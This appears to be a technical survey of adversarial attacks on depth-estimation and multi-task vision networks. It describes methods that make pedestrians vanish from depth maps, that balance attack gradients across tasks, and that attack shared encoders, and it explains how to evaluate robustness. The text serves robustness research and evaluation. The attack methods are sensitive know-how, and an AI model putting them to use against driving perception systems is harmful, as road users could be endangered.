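The training loss isn't always a good choice for the attack. The logarithmic loss by Eigen and colleagues penalises errors less when all pixels share them. An attacker can therefore raise this loss twice as much by making half the pixels too far and half too close, by equal amounts in log depth, as by shifting the whole scene nearer or farther by that amount.

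### Changes of scale can vanish in the scoring

Suppose an attack makes a perfect model place everything 10% too far away. At every pixel, the relative error is |1.1z − z| / z = 0.1, where z is the true depth, so Abs Rel is 0.1. Threshold accuracy stays at 100%, since 1.1 is below the threshold of 1.25.

Many evaluations first rescale the prediction, multiplying it by

s = median(true depth) / median(predicted depth)

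Here s = 1/1.1, which turns 1.1z back into z. Abs Rel drops to 0, so the results don't show the attack. If the model already had some error before the attack, its score under attack equals its clean score.

Rescaling can also make an error appear in the wrong pixels. Suppose an attack makes the nearest 60% of pixels look 10% farther away and leaves the rest unchanged. The median pixel is among those shifted, so rescaling roughly restores them and makes the unchanged background look about 9% too close.

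Evaluators rescale the predictions of a network trained on video from a single camera because those predictions have no fixed unit. The network can't tell a street from one twice as large that the camera crosses twice as fast. Training on pairs of images from two cameras a known distance apart fixes the unit. Wong and colleagues wanted to study attacks on scale, so they chose the version of Monodepth2 trained on such pairs. Monodepth2 is the model from *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*.

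Some recent models predict only relative depth, and their evaluators often fit a shift as well as a scale. If they do this in inverse depth, they fit s · q + t to the true values, where q is the predicted inverse depth. Lowering q by 0.01 everywhere then doesn't change the score either, although it doubles the predicted distance of a point at 50 metres. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) reports separate scores for predictions aligned in depth and in disparity. In its tables, MoGe-2 has a relative error of 4.8% on KITTI after alignment in depth, and making all its predictions 10% larger wouldn't change that number.

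If a model predicts depth only up to scale, placing everything 10% too far away doesn't count as an error. To lower the model's score, an attack has to change the proportions of the scene, for example by moving a car relative to the road. But a robot needs distances in metres, so the model's output has to be converted. If the robot uses a fixed conversion factor, an attack that increases every depth by 10% also increases the robot's distance estimates by 10%. A tester can check for this by fitting the scale on the clean image and using the same scale for the attacked one.

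### The tenfold error on KITTI

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, ran untargeted, targeted and universal attacks on KITTI. They trained four networks with similar decoders, each using a different standard convolutional image classifier as its encoder. The perturbation budget was 16, twice the 8 common in segmentation papers. Their iterative attacks took 20 steps of size 1, and one version added momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step. The loss was the squared distance from the true depth, and they measured the damage with RMSE, so the attack maximised almost the same quantity they used to evaluate it.

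The table gives RMSE in metres. The transfer column shows the worst result from a perturbation made on one of the other three networks.

| Encoder | Clean | One step | 20 steps, no momentum | Worst transfer | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| VGG-16 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 37.4 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 42.3 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.7 | 12.5 | 25.3 | 10.2 | not tested |

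The paper's claim of up to ten times the original error comes from ResNet-50, whose RMSE rose from 4.17 to 42.27 metres in a white-box attack. The same attack multiplied ResNet-101's RMSE by 5.4. Perturbations made on one network and applied to another multiplied the error by 1.3 to 4.0. Single-step perturbations sometimes transferred better than 20-step ones. Those made on ResNet-18 raised ResNet-101's error to 10.2 metres with one step and to 8.0 metres with 20 steps without momentum.

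The targeted attacks are more informative for a driver, because RMSE alone doesn't show where in the scene these errors lie. Zhang and colleagues used another network to outline cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 metres away, and set C to 100 metres. The average predicted distance of these objects rose from about 21 metres on clean images to between 57 and 80 metres after the strongest white-box attack, depending on the encoder. Transferred perturbations raised it to 36 metres at most, and usually to less than 28.

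In one example, the attack could make a car at 11.4 metres appear anywhere from 4.4 to 80.8 metres away. The authors describe this as moving objects to an arbitrary distance, which slightly overstates the result given these limits. They also write that the rest of the depth map barely changed, but they support this only with example images, because their score covers just the masked object.

A universal perturbation did much less damage. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 17,913 images, and it multiplied RMSE by about 1.7, against eight to ten for perturbations made for each image on the same three networks. (They also trained a version that attacks a segmentation network at the same time.)

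### Rescaling a street and removing a pedestrian

Wong and colleagues studied attacks with a specific target. They used 200 KITTI images of 640 by 192 pixels and optimised each perturbation for 500 steps. Their budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.5 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. In a separate test, 28 people looked at 20 altered images among 40 pairs and spotted one altered image on average.

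The score for each attack is the relative error between the prediction and the target, so a lower number means a more successful attack. If the target is 10% closer or farther, the unperturbed image gives an error of 11% or 9% respectively. With a budget of 0.5, the attack on Monodepth2 reduced this to about 3%, though a perturbation that small may not survive in a saved image. A budget of 5 brought the error below 0.5%. The same budget made predicted scenes 30% closer or farther with an error of about 1%. At 45%, the average error stayed below 2%, but results varied much more between images.

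Changing the layout of the scene was harder than changing its scale. Mirroring it left to right needed about twice as much total perturbation as a 10% change of scale. Turning it upside down mostly failed. Even with the largest perturbations allowed, the error was about 15%, and pieces of cars and road remained at the bottom. Given an upside-down photograph, the network still predicted that the lower half, now sky, was closer. It had apparently learned from street images that whatever is at the bottom is near, and the perturbation couldn't override this. On indoor scenes, a different network was easier to fool into predicting an upside-down scene than a mirrored one, though this test used only 20 images.

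Semantic labels allow more selective attacks. Attacks could move all vehicles 10% closer or farther with an error of about 1%, but the error was about 6% for people and traffic signs. To remove one pedestrian, Wong and colleagues filled the pedestrian's outline in the target map by interpolating the depth around its edge. In their examples, pedestrians and cyclists vanish from the depth map and the road ahead looks clear. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) used projected light to make parts of real objects disappear from the depth map.

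Wong and colleagues made parts of a pedestrian disappear from the depth output by perturbing only the pixels outside the person's outline. When they perturbed only the pixels inside it, some people vanished and others lost only their edges. The network evidently uses the surroundings to judge an object's distance. They also moved objects in the depth output sideways by about 8% of the image, which put a cyclist directly in front of the car, and lifted cars by about 42%, so that they seemed to fly. These results come from selected pictures without a success rate, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

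Targeted perturbations didn't transfer between networks. This fits the KITTI results by Zhang and colleagues, whose transferred perturbations raised the overall error much more readily than they moved an object to a chosen distance. An attacker with several likely targets can do better by optimising one perturbation for all of them. A perturbation optimised for both Monodepth and Monodepth2 worked on each network as well as one made for that network alone.

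Wong and colleagues concluded that their attacks posed no danger outside the laboratory, because each perturbation took about 12 seconds to compute and the perturbations transferred poorly.

### Newer depth models

Generating a perturbation is no longer slow for every model. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, a transformer that takes one or more images and predicts depth maps, camera positions and a 3D point cloud. They trained a second network to produce the perturbation in a single pass, which takes 50 to 500 milliseconds depending on the number of images. Training took about 20 days on one graphics card, but the attacker only has to train the network once.

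The attack minimises the average distance of the predicted points from the origin, which pulls the whole scene towards a single point. On single everyday photographs, the distance between the clean and attacked point clouds was 0.53 for random noise, 0.57 for a universal perturbation, 1.54 for 20 steps of PGD and 1.57 for the trained generator. Universal perturbations again did poorly, and the generator matched or slightly beat PGD in nearly every setting.

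Song, Luo and colleagues don't give a value for ε, but the image quality they report corresponds to a typical change of about 8 out of 255, so the largest change must be at least that. They show the damage to the depth maps only in a figure. The attack could also improve its objective by shrinking the whole scene uniformly, which rescaling would undo. Measuring the error after alignment would therefore better show whether the scene keeps its shape.

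In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report results for attacks on single-image depth models built on DINOv2, the family of pretrained encoders that Depth Anything also uses. They ran 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 on NYUv2.

| Encoder | Abs Rel, clean | Abs Rel, attacked | RMSE, clean | RMSE, attacked |
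|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.40 m | 0.65 m |
| DINOv2 ViT-L (larger) | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.37 m | 0.59 m |

RMSE rose by about 60%, far less than the tenfold increase on KITTI. The smaller increase doesn't show that these encoders are more robust, because the KITTI attack had twice the budget and twice as many steps, and the much shorter distances indoors limit how large the errors can be. The indoor attack also served only as a baseline for a defence, so a stronger attack may do more damage. For the smaller encoder, the squared error divided by the true depth rose sixfold, which suggests that some pixels or images had very large errors while most changed little.

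An attacker can also target such an encoder without knowing which decoder follows it. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) use PGD with a budget of 8 to turn the encoder's features away from their original direction. They tested the effect on tasks including classification and segmentation, but not on depth. A depth decoder attached to the same encoder would receive the same corrupted features, but the resulting depth error has not been measured.

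## Fooling both outputs with one perturbation

The obvious way to corrupt both maps with one perturbation is to run PGD on the sum of the segmentation and depth losses. But this sum can rise a lot while one output stays nearly intact or even improves.

### How the summed loss fails

In an image with only two colour values, each gradient is a pair of numbers. If the segmentation gradient is (1, 0) and the depth gradient is (−6, 8), the depth gradient is ten times as long. The two also conflict. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.6, so a step along either gradient lowers the other task's loss.

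The gradients add up to (−5, 8). A step of length 1 in this direction raises the depth loss by about 10 and lowers the segmentation loss by 0.53, so the total loss rises even though the class map gets slightly better.

Now divide each gradient by its length before adding. The segmentation gradient stays at (1, 0), the depth gradient becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and the sum is (0.4, 0.8). A step of length 1 in this direction raises the segmentation loss by 0.45 and the depth loss by 4.5. In general, if the cosine between the gradients is c, each loss gets a share

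√((1 + c)/2)

of the largest rise that a step of this length could give it. The share is 45% here and 71% for unrelated gradients (c = 0). Both losses rise unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the combined gradient, which weakens this guarantee. In the example, the sign step still raises both losses, but with other gradients it can lower one of them. For instance, the gradients (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1), both of length 1, add up to (0.6, 0.2). The sign step then raises both colour values by 1, which lowers the first loss by 0.2, since 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

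Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested real networks in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, training models on Taskonomy and attacking them with 25 steps of PGD at ε = 8. On a model for depth and segmentation, attacking the depth loss alone raised the depth error by 574%, but attacking the sum of the two losses raised it by only 199%. The segmentation error rose by 86% when they attacked segmentation alone and by 85% when they attacked the sum. Attacking the sum therefore did about two thirds less damage to depth than attacking depth alone, with no extra damage to segmentation. Segmentation dominated the sum in this model, whereas depth dominates it in the two-value example.

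Mao and colleagues expect some loss of this kind, because a perturbation for a single task doesn't have to fool any other. In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues found the same dominance on NYUv2, where an attack on the summed loss affected the tasks much as an attack on segmentation alone did. They add that in UniNet, a 2021 study, an attack on the summed loss also did most of its damage to only some of the tasks.

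### Choosing the weights

The simplest remedy is to multiply the segmentation gradient by a fixed weight w. In the example, the combined gradient is then (w − 6, 8). A step along it raises the segmentation loss only if w is above 6, and the depth loss only if w is below 16.7. The loss weights used in training may fall outside this range, because they balance updates to the network rather than changes to the pixels. The range also differs between images and changes during the attack.

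Normalising each task's gradient adapts the task weights automatically. For sign steps, the natural measure of a gradient's size is its ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), because FGSM raises a loss by about ε times that norm. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm expresses each task's progress as a share of the loss increase that one step could achieve on that task alone.

Another option is to take the sign of each task's gradient, then add the signs. Where the two signs differ, they cancel, and the attack leaves that colour value unchanged. Neither loss falls, at least for small steps, but if the gradients are unrelated, this happens to about half the colour values.

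Researchers who train joint models also have to deal with conflicting gradients. *Towards Calibrated Gradient based Multi Task Learning* (2026) describes two methods they use. PCGrad removes the conflicting component from each gradient before adding the gradients together. MGDA finds the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. An attacker can use either method by stepping in the direction that increases the losses instead of reducing them. The table compares the directions for the two-value example.

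| Direction of a step of length 1 | Change in segmentation loss | Change in depth loss |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation gradient only | +1.00 | −6.00 |
| Depth gradient only | −0.60 | +10.00 |
| Plain sum | −0.53 | +9.96 |
| Sum of unit-length gradients | +0.45 | +4.47 |
| PCGrad | +0.08 | +7.53 |
| MGDA | +0.75 | +0.75 |

MGDA makes the smaller of the two increases in loss as large as possible. However, the result depends on the units used for depth, so switching to millimetres would change it.

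*The Weighted Gradient Attack.* Ghamizi and colleagues proposed an attack, WGD, that updates the weights at every step. For each task i, it compares the current loss with the loss on the clean image,

L̃ᵢ(t) = Lᵢ(t) / Lᵢ(0)

and multiplies the task's gradient by this ratio divided by its average over the tasks. At the clean image every ratio is 1, so WGD begins as the plain sum and does nothing about gradients of different lengths.

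Ghamizi and colleagues adapted the ratio from GradNorm, a training method that gives more weight to tasks that learn slowly. Losses fall during training, so a small ratio marks a task that learns quickly. Under attack, losses rise, and a large ratio marks a task that the attack has already damaged. The paper still describes a task with a smaller ratio as "faster to perturb", which doesn't fit a rising loss. If the segmentation loss has tripled and the depth loss hasn't changed, the ratios are 3 and 1, and the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. The formula as printed therefore gives more weight to segmentation, even though the attack has already damaged it more.

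Zhang, Liu and colleagues also interpret WGD as favouring the tasks it has already damaged most, and suggest this as a reason for its weaker results in their tests. An implementation with the ratio inverted would favour the least damaged tasks instead. A tester should therefore check the direction of the ratio in the paper's appendix algorithm and the released code before relying on WGD.

WGD's reported strength is also hard to attribute to the weights. On a network that predicts only depth, the single weight is always 1, so WGD should match PGD. Yet Ghamizi and colleagues report that WGD raised the depth error by 1,357% and PGD by 561%. The two runs must have differed in some other way, such as the number or size of the steps. Such a difference, rather than the weights, may also explain their finding that WGD overcomes the apparent protection from reweighting the tasks in training.

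*Dynamic balancing.* The method by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, DGBA, divides each gradient by its task's current loss:

δ-step ∝ sign( Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ / Lᵢ )

Since ∇L / L is the gradient of log L, each step is meant to increase the sum of the log losses. Doubling one loss counts as much as doubling the other, whatever their units. If the segmentation loss triples, its weight drops to a third, whereas WGD as printed would increase the weight.

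DGBA divides by the loss rather than by the gradient's length, so its step can still lower one of the losses. In the two-value example, it is equivalent to setting w to the depth loss divided by the segmentation loss. If the depth loss is 5 and the segmentation loss is 0.5, w is 10 and a step along the combined gradient raises both losses. If the depth loss is 10 instead, w is 20 and the step lowers the depth loss.

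Zhang, Liu and colleagues justify the method by treating each loss as linear within the budget, and estimate that curvature adds less than 0.4% at ε = 8. Their bound leaves out most interactions between colour values, and their results contradict it. On three separate networks, DGBA scored 39 with one step and 73 with many steps. If the losses were linear, the extra steps would have gained nothing. The attack doesn't depend on linearity, because it recomputes the gradients at every step.

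The table shows scores for PGD at ε = 8. The score is the average percentage by which the attack worsens each task's results. The NYUv2 models' tasks are segmentation, depth and surface normals (the direction each surface faces).

| Model | Segmentation only | Depth only | Plain sum | Sum of signs | DGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks | 28 | 62 | 51 | 68 | 73 |
| Partly shared encoder | 34 | 81 | 69 | 89 | 94 |
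| Fully shared encoder | 47 | 106 | 59 | 84 | 89 |

DGBA beat the plain sum on all three. It also beat the best fixed weights from a grid search in 49 of 50 comparisons, though the grid never gave one task more than eight times the weight of another.

On the fully shared encoder, the usual design of a joint model, attacking depth alone scored highest. This largely reflects how the score is calculated, because mIoU can fall by at most 100%, while a depth error can rise by several hundred per cent. An attack that ruins only the depth map can therefore have a higher average than one that damages all three outputs. Small differences between scores are also unreliable, since the paper gives DGBA's score on this model as 88.5 in one table and 69.6 in another, with the same budget.

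An attacker who needs both outputs to fail can aim at the less damaged one instead. *Robust Multi-task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-max Optimization* criticises attacks on the overall loss for ignoring how hard each task is to attack. The general form of a min-max attack is

maximise over δ: min over w of Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ(x + δ), with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

The inner minimum puts all the weight on the task with the lowest loss, so the attack makes progress only when that loss rises. The attacker must first put the losses on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its clean value. Otherwise the choice of units can determine which task has the lowest loss.

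### One perturbation for every image

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attacked depth networks on KITTI and raised the error up to tenfold. They also computed universal perturbations against depth and segmentation together. These targeted a depth network trained on KITTI and a separate PSPNet trained on Cityscapes, not a joint model. They divided each gradient by its ℓ1 norm and gave both tasks a weight of 0.5.

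No large dataset had both kinds of labels, so the depth part pushed predictions away from the true distances, and the segmentation part pushed each pixel towards its least likely class. (As printed, the formula adds both gradients. The segmentation gradient needs a minus sign, since moving towards a class means lowering its loss.)

The table gives the depth error under the universal perturbation, as RMSE in metres.

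| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Iterative, depth only | 6.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Iterative, both tasks | 5.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| With momentum, depth only | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| With momentum, both tasks | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

With momentum, adding the segmentation goal made the attack on depth stronger, contrary to what Mao and colleagues' argument would suggest. The paper suggests that segmentation supplies information the depth loss lacks. The second goal might also keep the universal perturbation from overfitting the training images, which would help it work on unseen ones. Neither explanation accounts for why the attack without momentum became weaker on all three networks. The paper shows a corrupted class map in one example but gives no segmentation scores, so it doesn't establish how well the perturbation fooled both outputs.

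*Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator to produce the perturbations. Like the models it attacks, the generator has one encoder and a separate decoder for each task. Training uses the logarithm of each task's loss so that no task dominates, and DGBA follows the gradient of the same quantity.

Despite the title, each decoder produces a perturbation for its own task. An attacker who wants to corrupt both depth and segmentation therefore gets two altered images, and the paper doesn't report how either image affects the other task's output.

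The generator still achieved strong results on a joint NYUv2 model at ε = 5. Perturbations made for each image cut mIoU from 18.6 to 1.3 and raised the average depth error from 0.63 to 1.80. Universal perturbations cut mIoU to 5.1 and raised the depth error to 1.65, so they were nearly as effective against depth. Separately trained generators did about equally well (1.3 and 1.85 with a perturbation for each image), so sharing an encoder mostly saved computation. It reduced the time needed to produce all three perturbations from 342 to 126 milliseconds.

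Guo and colleagues also applied the perturbations to a second joint model with a different design. Its mIoU fell from 21.0 to 8.8 and its depth error rose from 0.64 to 1.41. Both models scored low on clean images, however, and a more accurate model might respond differently.

### Damage to the output the attacker ignored

An attack on one output usually damages the other too. Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, measured this on OmniDet, a network for the fisheye cameras around a car that has one encoder and separate decoders for distance, segmentation, moving objects and object detection. They attacked one task at a time on 100 images, with 50 steps each, and recorded the effect on all four outputs.

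Mean average precision (mAP) measures detection performance, and higher is better. The distance error is the RMSE between the network's attacked and clean outputs, so it is zero before the attack. The other columns show relative changes. All the attacks in the table are untargeted except the one in the second row.

| White-box attack on | Distance error | Segmentation mIoU | Motion mIoU | Detection mAP |
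|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14% | −3% | −13% |
| Distance, making near pixels far | 0.288 | −40% | −4% | −39% |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | −87% | −5% | −38% |
| Motion | 0.018 | −11% | −26% | −19% |
| Detection | 0.012 | −5% | −2% | −40% |

Attacking distance estimation affected segmentation more than the reverse. An attack that made near pixels look far cut mIoU by 40%, more than the 32% from a targeted segmentation attack that erased vehicles or roads. The untargeted segmentation attack ruined the class map but shifted distances by only 0.032, compared with 0.026 from slightly blurring the clean image. Attacks on other tasks had little effect on the motion decoder, probably because it compares two frames and the attacks altered only one.

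The targeted distance attack also changed the predicted distances by more than twice as much as the untargeted one. One possible reason is that the untargeted attack maximised the squared difference from the network's output on the clean image, a loss whose gradient is zero at the start.

Without access to gradients, Sobh and colleagues tested 25 noisy copies of the image at each step and moved towards the more damaging ones. These attacks needed larger perturbations and were less selective than gradient-based ones. One attack meant to make moving objects look static lowered the motion score by 14%, the segmentation score by 25% and the detection score by 35%. They left attacks on several tasks at once to future work, so their results show that attacking one task can harm others, but not what a joint attack could achieve.

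Zhang, Liu and colleagues varied how much of the encoder the tasks shared and attacked one task at a time. They report a transfer ratio, the average damage to the other tasks divided by the damage to the attacked one. Between separate networks and a fully shared encoder, the ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 for attacks on depth.

The attack here is APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Combining the ratios with the overall scores gives the approximate damage to each task. The low ratio for depth is misleading because the damage to depth is large.

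| Attacked task | Separate networks: attacked task | Separate networks: average of the others | Shared encoder: attacked task | Shared encoder: average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 89% | 2% | 88% | 41% |
| Surface normals | 53% | 9% | 101% | 54% |
| Depth | 189% | 19% | 308% | 46% |

With a shared encoder, attacks on depth therefore damaged the other outputs at least as much as attacks on segmentation did. Sharing clearly increased spillover in these tests, but the fully shared model's smaller size (21 million parameters against 64 million) may also have contributed.

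Some attackers would rather avoid spillover. If the class map stays clean while the depth map is wrong, a system that checks only the class map won't notice. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) deals with this goal, degrading chosen tasks while preserving the others. In terms of losses, the attacker gives the protected task a negative weight:

maximise L(depth) − c · L(segmentation), with c > 0

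Conflicting gradients then help the attacker. In the two-value example, a step along the depth gradient also lowers the segmentation loss. To keep segmentation unchanged, the attacker can step along (0, 1), which raises the depth loss by 8, compared with 10 for the best unrestricted step.

### Attacking the shared encoder

Spillover suggests a more direct approach, which is to corrupt the encoder's features and let both decoders fail. Writing E for the encoder, the attacker can solve

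maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This needs no labels, decoders or task weights, and gradients can't conflict because there is only one objective. The attack must start from a random point, as must a depth attack that measures error against the model's own clean prediction.

The disadvantage is that the attacker no longer controls what happens to the outputs. By the chain rule, each task's gradient with respect to the image is

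∇Lᵢ = Jᵀhᵢ

where J describes how the features respond to the pixels and hᵢ how the task's loss responds to the features. A feature attack uses J but ignores h. It may spend its budget on changes that neither decoder responds to, or on changes that matter to only one of them. An attacker with access to the decoders can avoid this by adding the task losses to the objective. Halmosi and Jelasity combined a feature loss with cross-entropy in this way when they broke the DDC-AT segmentation model.

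Feature attacks are most useful against general-purpose encoders such as DINOv2, whose weights are public. A developer can freeze such an encoder and train a small decoder on it for each task. An attacker who downloads the same encoder can compute its gradients exactly without seeing the decoders, and a single perturbation may also work against decoders that the developer adds later. But if the developer fine-tunes the encoder, the attacker has only an approximate copy and must rely on the perturbation transferring to the fine-tuned version.

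Pulfer and colleagues didn't test their encoder attack on depth estimation. For a joint model, the effect on the two outputs could be as uneven as it was in the driving network. To find out, a tester would need to run the encoder attack and score the depth and segmentation maps on the same altered images.

Other label-free attacks train a generator. *Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) uses self-supervision to shift the attention of vision models, with the aim of affecting several tasks at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues mention a 2023 generator that attacks independent models for different tasks, but note that nobody has demonstrated it on a model whose tasks share parameters.

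## Scoring a robustness test and finding out whether the attack was too weak

An attack on a joint model lowers mIoU and raises depth error, which are measured in different units. Researchers use two ratios to make these results comparable. Both depend on the model's accuracy before the attack, and neither shows whether a stronger attack would have done more damage.

### Two ratios and what they hide

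Klingner and colleagues divide the score under attack by the clean score:

Q = mIoU(attacked) / mIoU(clean)

Absolute scores are arguably a poor basis for comparing models that already differ on clean images. The ratio Q instead divides a model's score under attack by its score on clean images, so 1 means the attack did no damage and 0 means it reduced the score to zero. The same ratio works for depth error, but there damage raises it above 1, with no upper limit.

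Q measures the fraction of a model's performance that remains under attack, regardless of how good that performance was. A network that labels every pixel "road", whatever the image, therefore gets a perfect 1. A model that falls from 0.30 to 0.15 has a Q of 0.50, and one that falls from 0.80 to 0.36 has a Q of 0.45. The first looks more robust, but the second is more than twice as accurate under attack.

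Ghamizi and colleagues measure the increase in error instead. Their relative task vulnerability is

v = average over images of ( f(x + δ) − f(x) ) / f(x)

where f is the task's error, such as 1 − IoU for segmentation or the mean squared error for depth. Lower is better, and a v of 1 means that the attack doubled the error. They chose this measure because a success rate for a whole map would need a hand-picked threshold.

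The clean error in the denominator penalises accurate models. The table treats each pair of scores as if it came from a single image.

| Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Q | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The first two models perform equally badly under attack, but v is more than four times as high for the second because its clean error was 0.2 rather than 0.5. The third model is also more vulnerable than the first by this measure, even though its mIoU under attack is 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the first.

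If m is the clean mIoU, the two ratios are related by

v = (1 − Q) · m / (1 − m)

The factor m/(1 − m) is 1 for a clean mIoU of 0.5, 4 for 0.8 and 9 for 0.9. It is also the highest value that v can reach for segmentation. For depth, v has no upper limit, so its values for the two outputs aren't directly comparable.

Averaging ratios over images adds another distortion. Suppose two images have clean depth errors of 0.1 and 1 metre, and an attack adds 2 metres to each. The ratios of added error to clean error are 20 and 2, so v is 11. Dividing the average added error by the average clean error would give 3.6. The images on which the model did best dominate v, and a reader can't recompute it from a table of average errors.

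Either ratio therefore needs each task's clean and attacked scores beside it, in their original units. For segmentation, the scores are mIoU and the IoU of any class that matters for safety. For depth, the score is the error in metres or relative to the true distance, with a note on whether the evaluators rescaled the predictions.

### The same network under stronger attacks

Mao and colleagues attacked two single-task networks on Cityscapes, one for segmentation and one for depth, with ε = 4. In the table, the depth error is the average absolute error in the paper's units, and the ratios are calculated from the scores.

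| Attack | mIoU | Q | Depth error | Multiple of clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.58 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.0 |
| FGSM | 26.35 | 0.54 | 3.16 | 1.8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.04 | 0.27 | 6.96 | 3.9 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 11.41 | 0.23 | 8.81 | 4.9 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 10.49 | 0.22 | 10.23 | 5.7 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 0.21 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| With momentum, 100 steps | 9.90 | 0.20 | 12.04 | 6.7 |
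| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 0.10 | not run | not run |

A tester who used only FGSM would report that the segmentation network keeps over half its mIoU, but the same network keeps only a tenth under Houdini.

The last 50 steps of PGD lowered mIoU by only 0.3 points, which looks like convergence. Houdini then halved the score with the same number of steps. A plateau shows that one attack has stopped making progress, and another loss may still do much more damage. (Mao and colleagues didn't run Houdini on depth, since the absolute depth error already has a usable gradient.)

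Depth also needed more steps than segmentation. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered mIoU by 2.9 points but raised the depth error by 55%. Testers who choose the number of steps for a joint model by watching only the class map may overestimate how robust the depth output is.

### Seven checks

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because the gradients misdirect the attack, not because the model resists it. It can happen by accident, for example if a developer multiplies all the logits of a segmentation network by 100. The class map stays the same for every image, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But at a pixel where the true class led a single rival by 2, it now leads by 200, and the weight of the true-class logit in the cross-entropy gradient drops from 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single precision rounds this to zero, so PGD gets no gradient from the pixels whose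 predicted class it still has to change.

Carlini and colleagues list checks that would have exposed such problems in published defences. They warn that an ineffective defence can pass all of them, so a tester also has to consider how the particular model might cause an attack to fail without being robust.

If an attack has converged, doubling the number of steps shouldn't increase the damage. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on image classifiers at ε = 8 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1, though one case needed a million. They add that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

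If an attack does less damage with many steps than with one, it is probably faulty, or the gradients near the image point the wrong way. This happened in the original evaluation of Sabre, a defence whose accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one-step FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists this among several flaws in the evaluation and breaks Sabre by fixing one line of code.

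The step size matters too. PGD raised the depth error of the joint model by Ghamizi and colleagues by 574% (v = 5.7) when the loss weights were equal. Tuning the weights in training reduced v to 1.3. But under APGD, which adapts its step size, v was 17.2 with equal weights and 18.3 with tuned ones, so tuning had made plain PGD less effective without making the model more robust.

This check can't detect a gradient of exactly zero, because extra steps then change nothing and the attack appears to have converged.

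**Restarts.** Starting PGD from other random points shows whether the attack got stuck. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), 100 steps without restarts lowered a robust classifier's CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while adding 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from 1,000 test images, so its sampling error is about 1.6 points, which is smaller than the gap. Carlini and colleagues say that at least 10 starting points have worked well in earlier studies. If the results vary widely between starts, the loss surface is rough and a single run will overstate robustness.

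The network with the enlarged logits would immediately fail a check that uses several losses. DAG works with differences between logits rather than probabilities, so its gradient doesn't vanish.

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, tested a whole family of losses for segmentation,

L = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

where p is the probability of the true class. As q approaches 1, the loss becomes cross-entropy, and lower values shift the attack towards pixels that are still confidently right. With q = 0, a wrong pixel with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 0.01 and a correct pixel with p = 0.9 gets 0.09.

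The attack ran for 300 steps with each of six values of q. On an adversarially trained UPerNet at ε = 12, cross-entropy reduced pixel accuracy to 52.4%, the best single value of q reduced it to 31.5%, and a combination of several values reduced it to 27.2%.

A gap of this size shows that cross-entropy was a weak attack, but it doesn't show that the model masks its gradients. Masking is more likely when a second loss removes nearly all the remaining performance. This happened with DDC-AT and with another PSPNet that Halmosi and Jelasity tested, which was trained half on clean images. On that second model, 120 steps of PGD left an mIoU of 14.7, while their feature attack CIRA+ left 0.7. On a PSPNet trained only on attacked images, CIRA+ left a slightly higher mIoU than PGD (13.8 against 11.3).

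Damage must increase with the attack's budget ε, until the model fails completely. At ε = 128, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey image. The model then outputs the same class and depth maps for every scene, so no joint model can beat the best fixed pair of maps at that budget. If the measured damage levels off before this point, the attack's optimisation is stuck.

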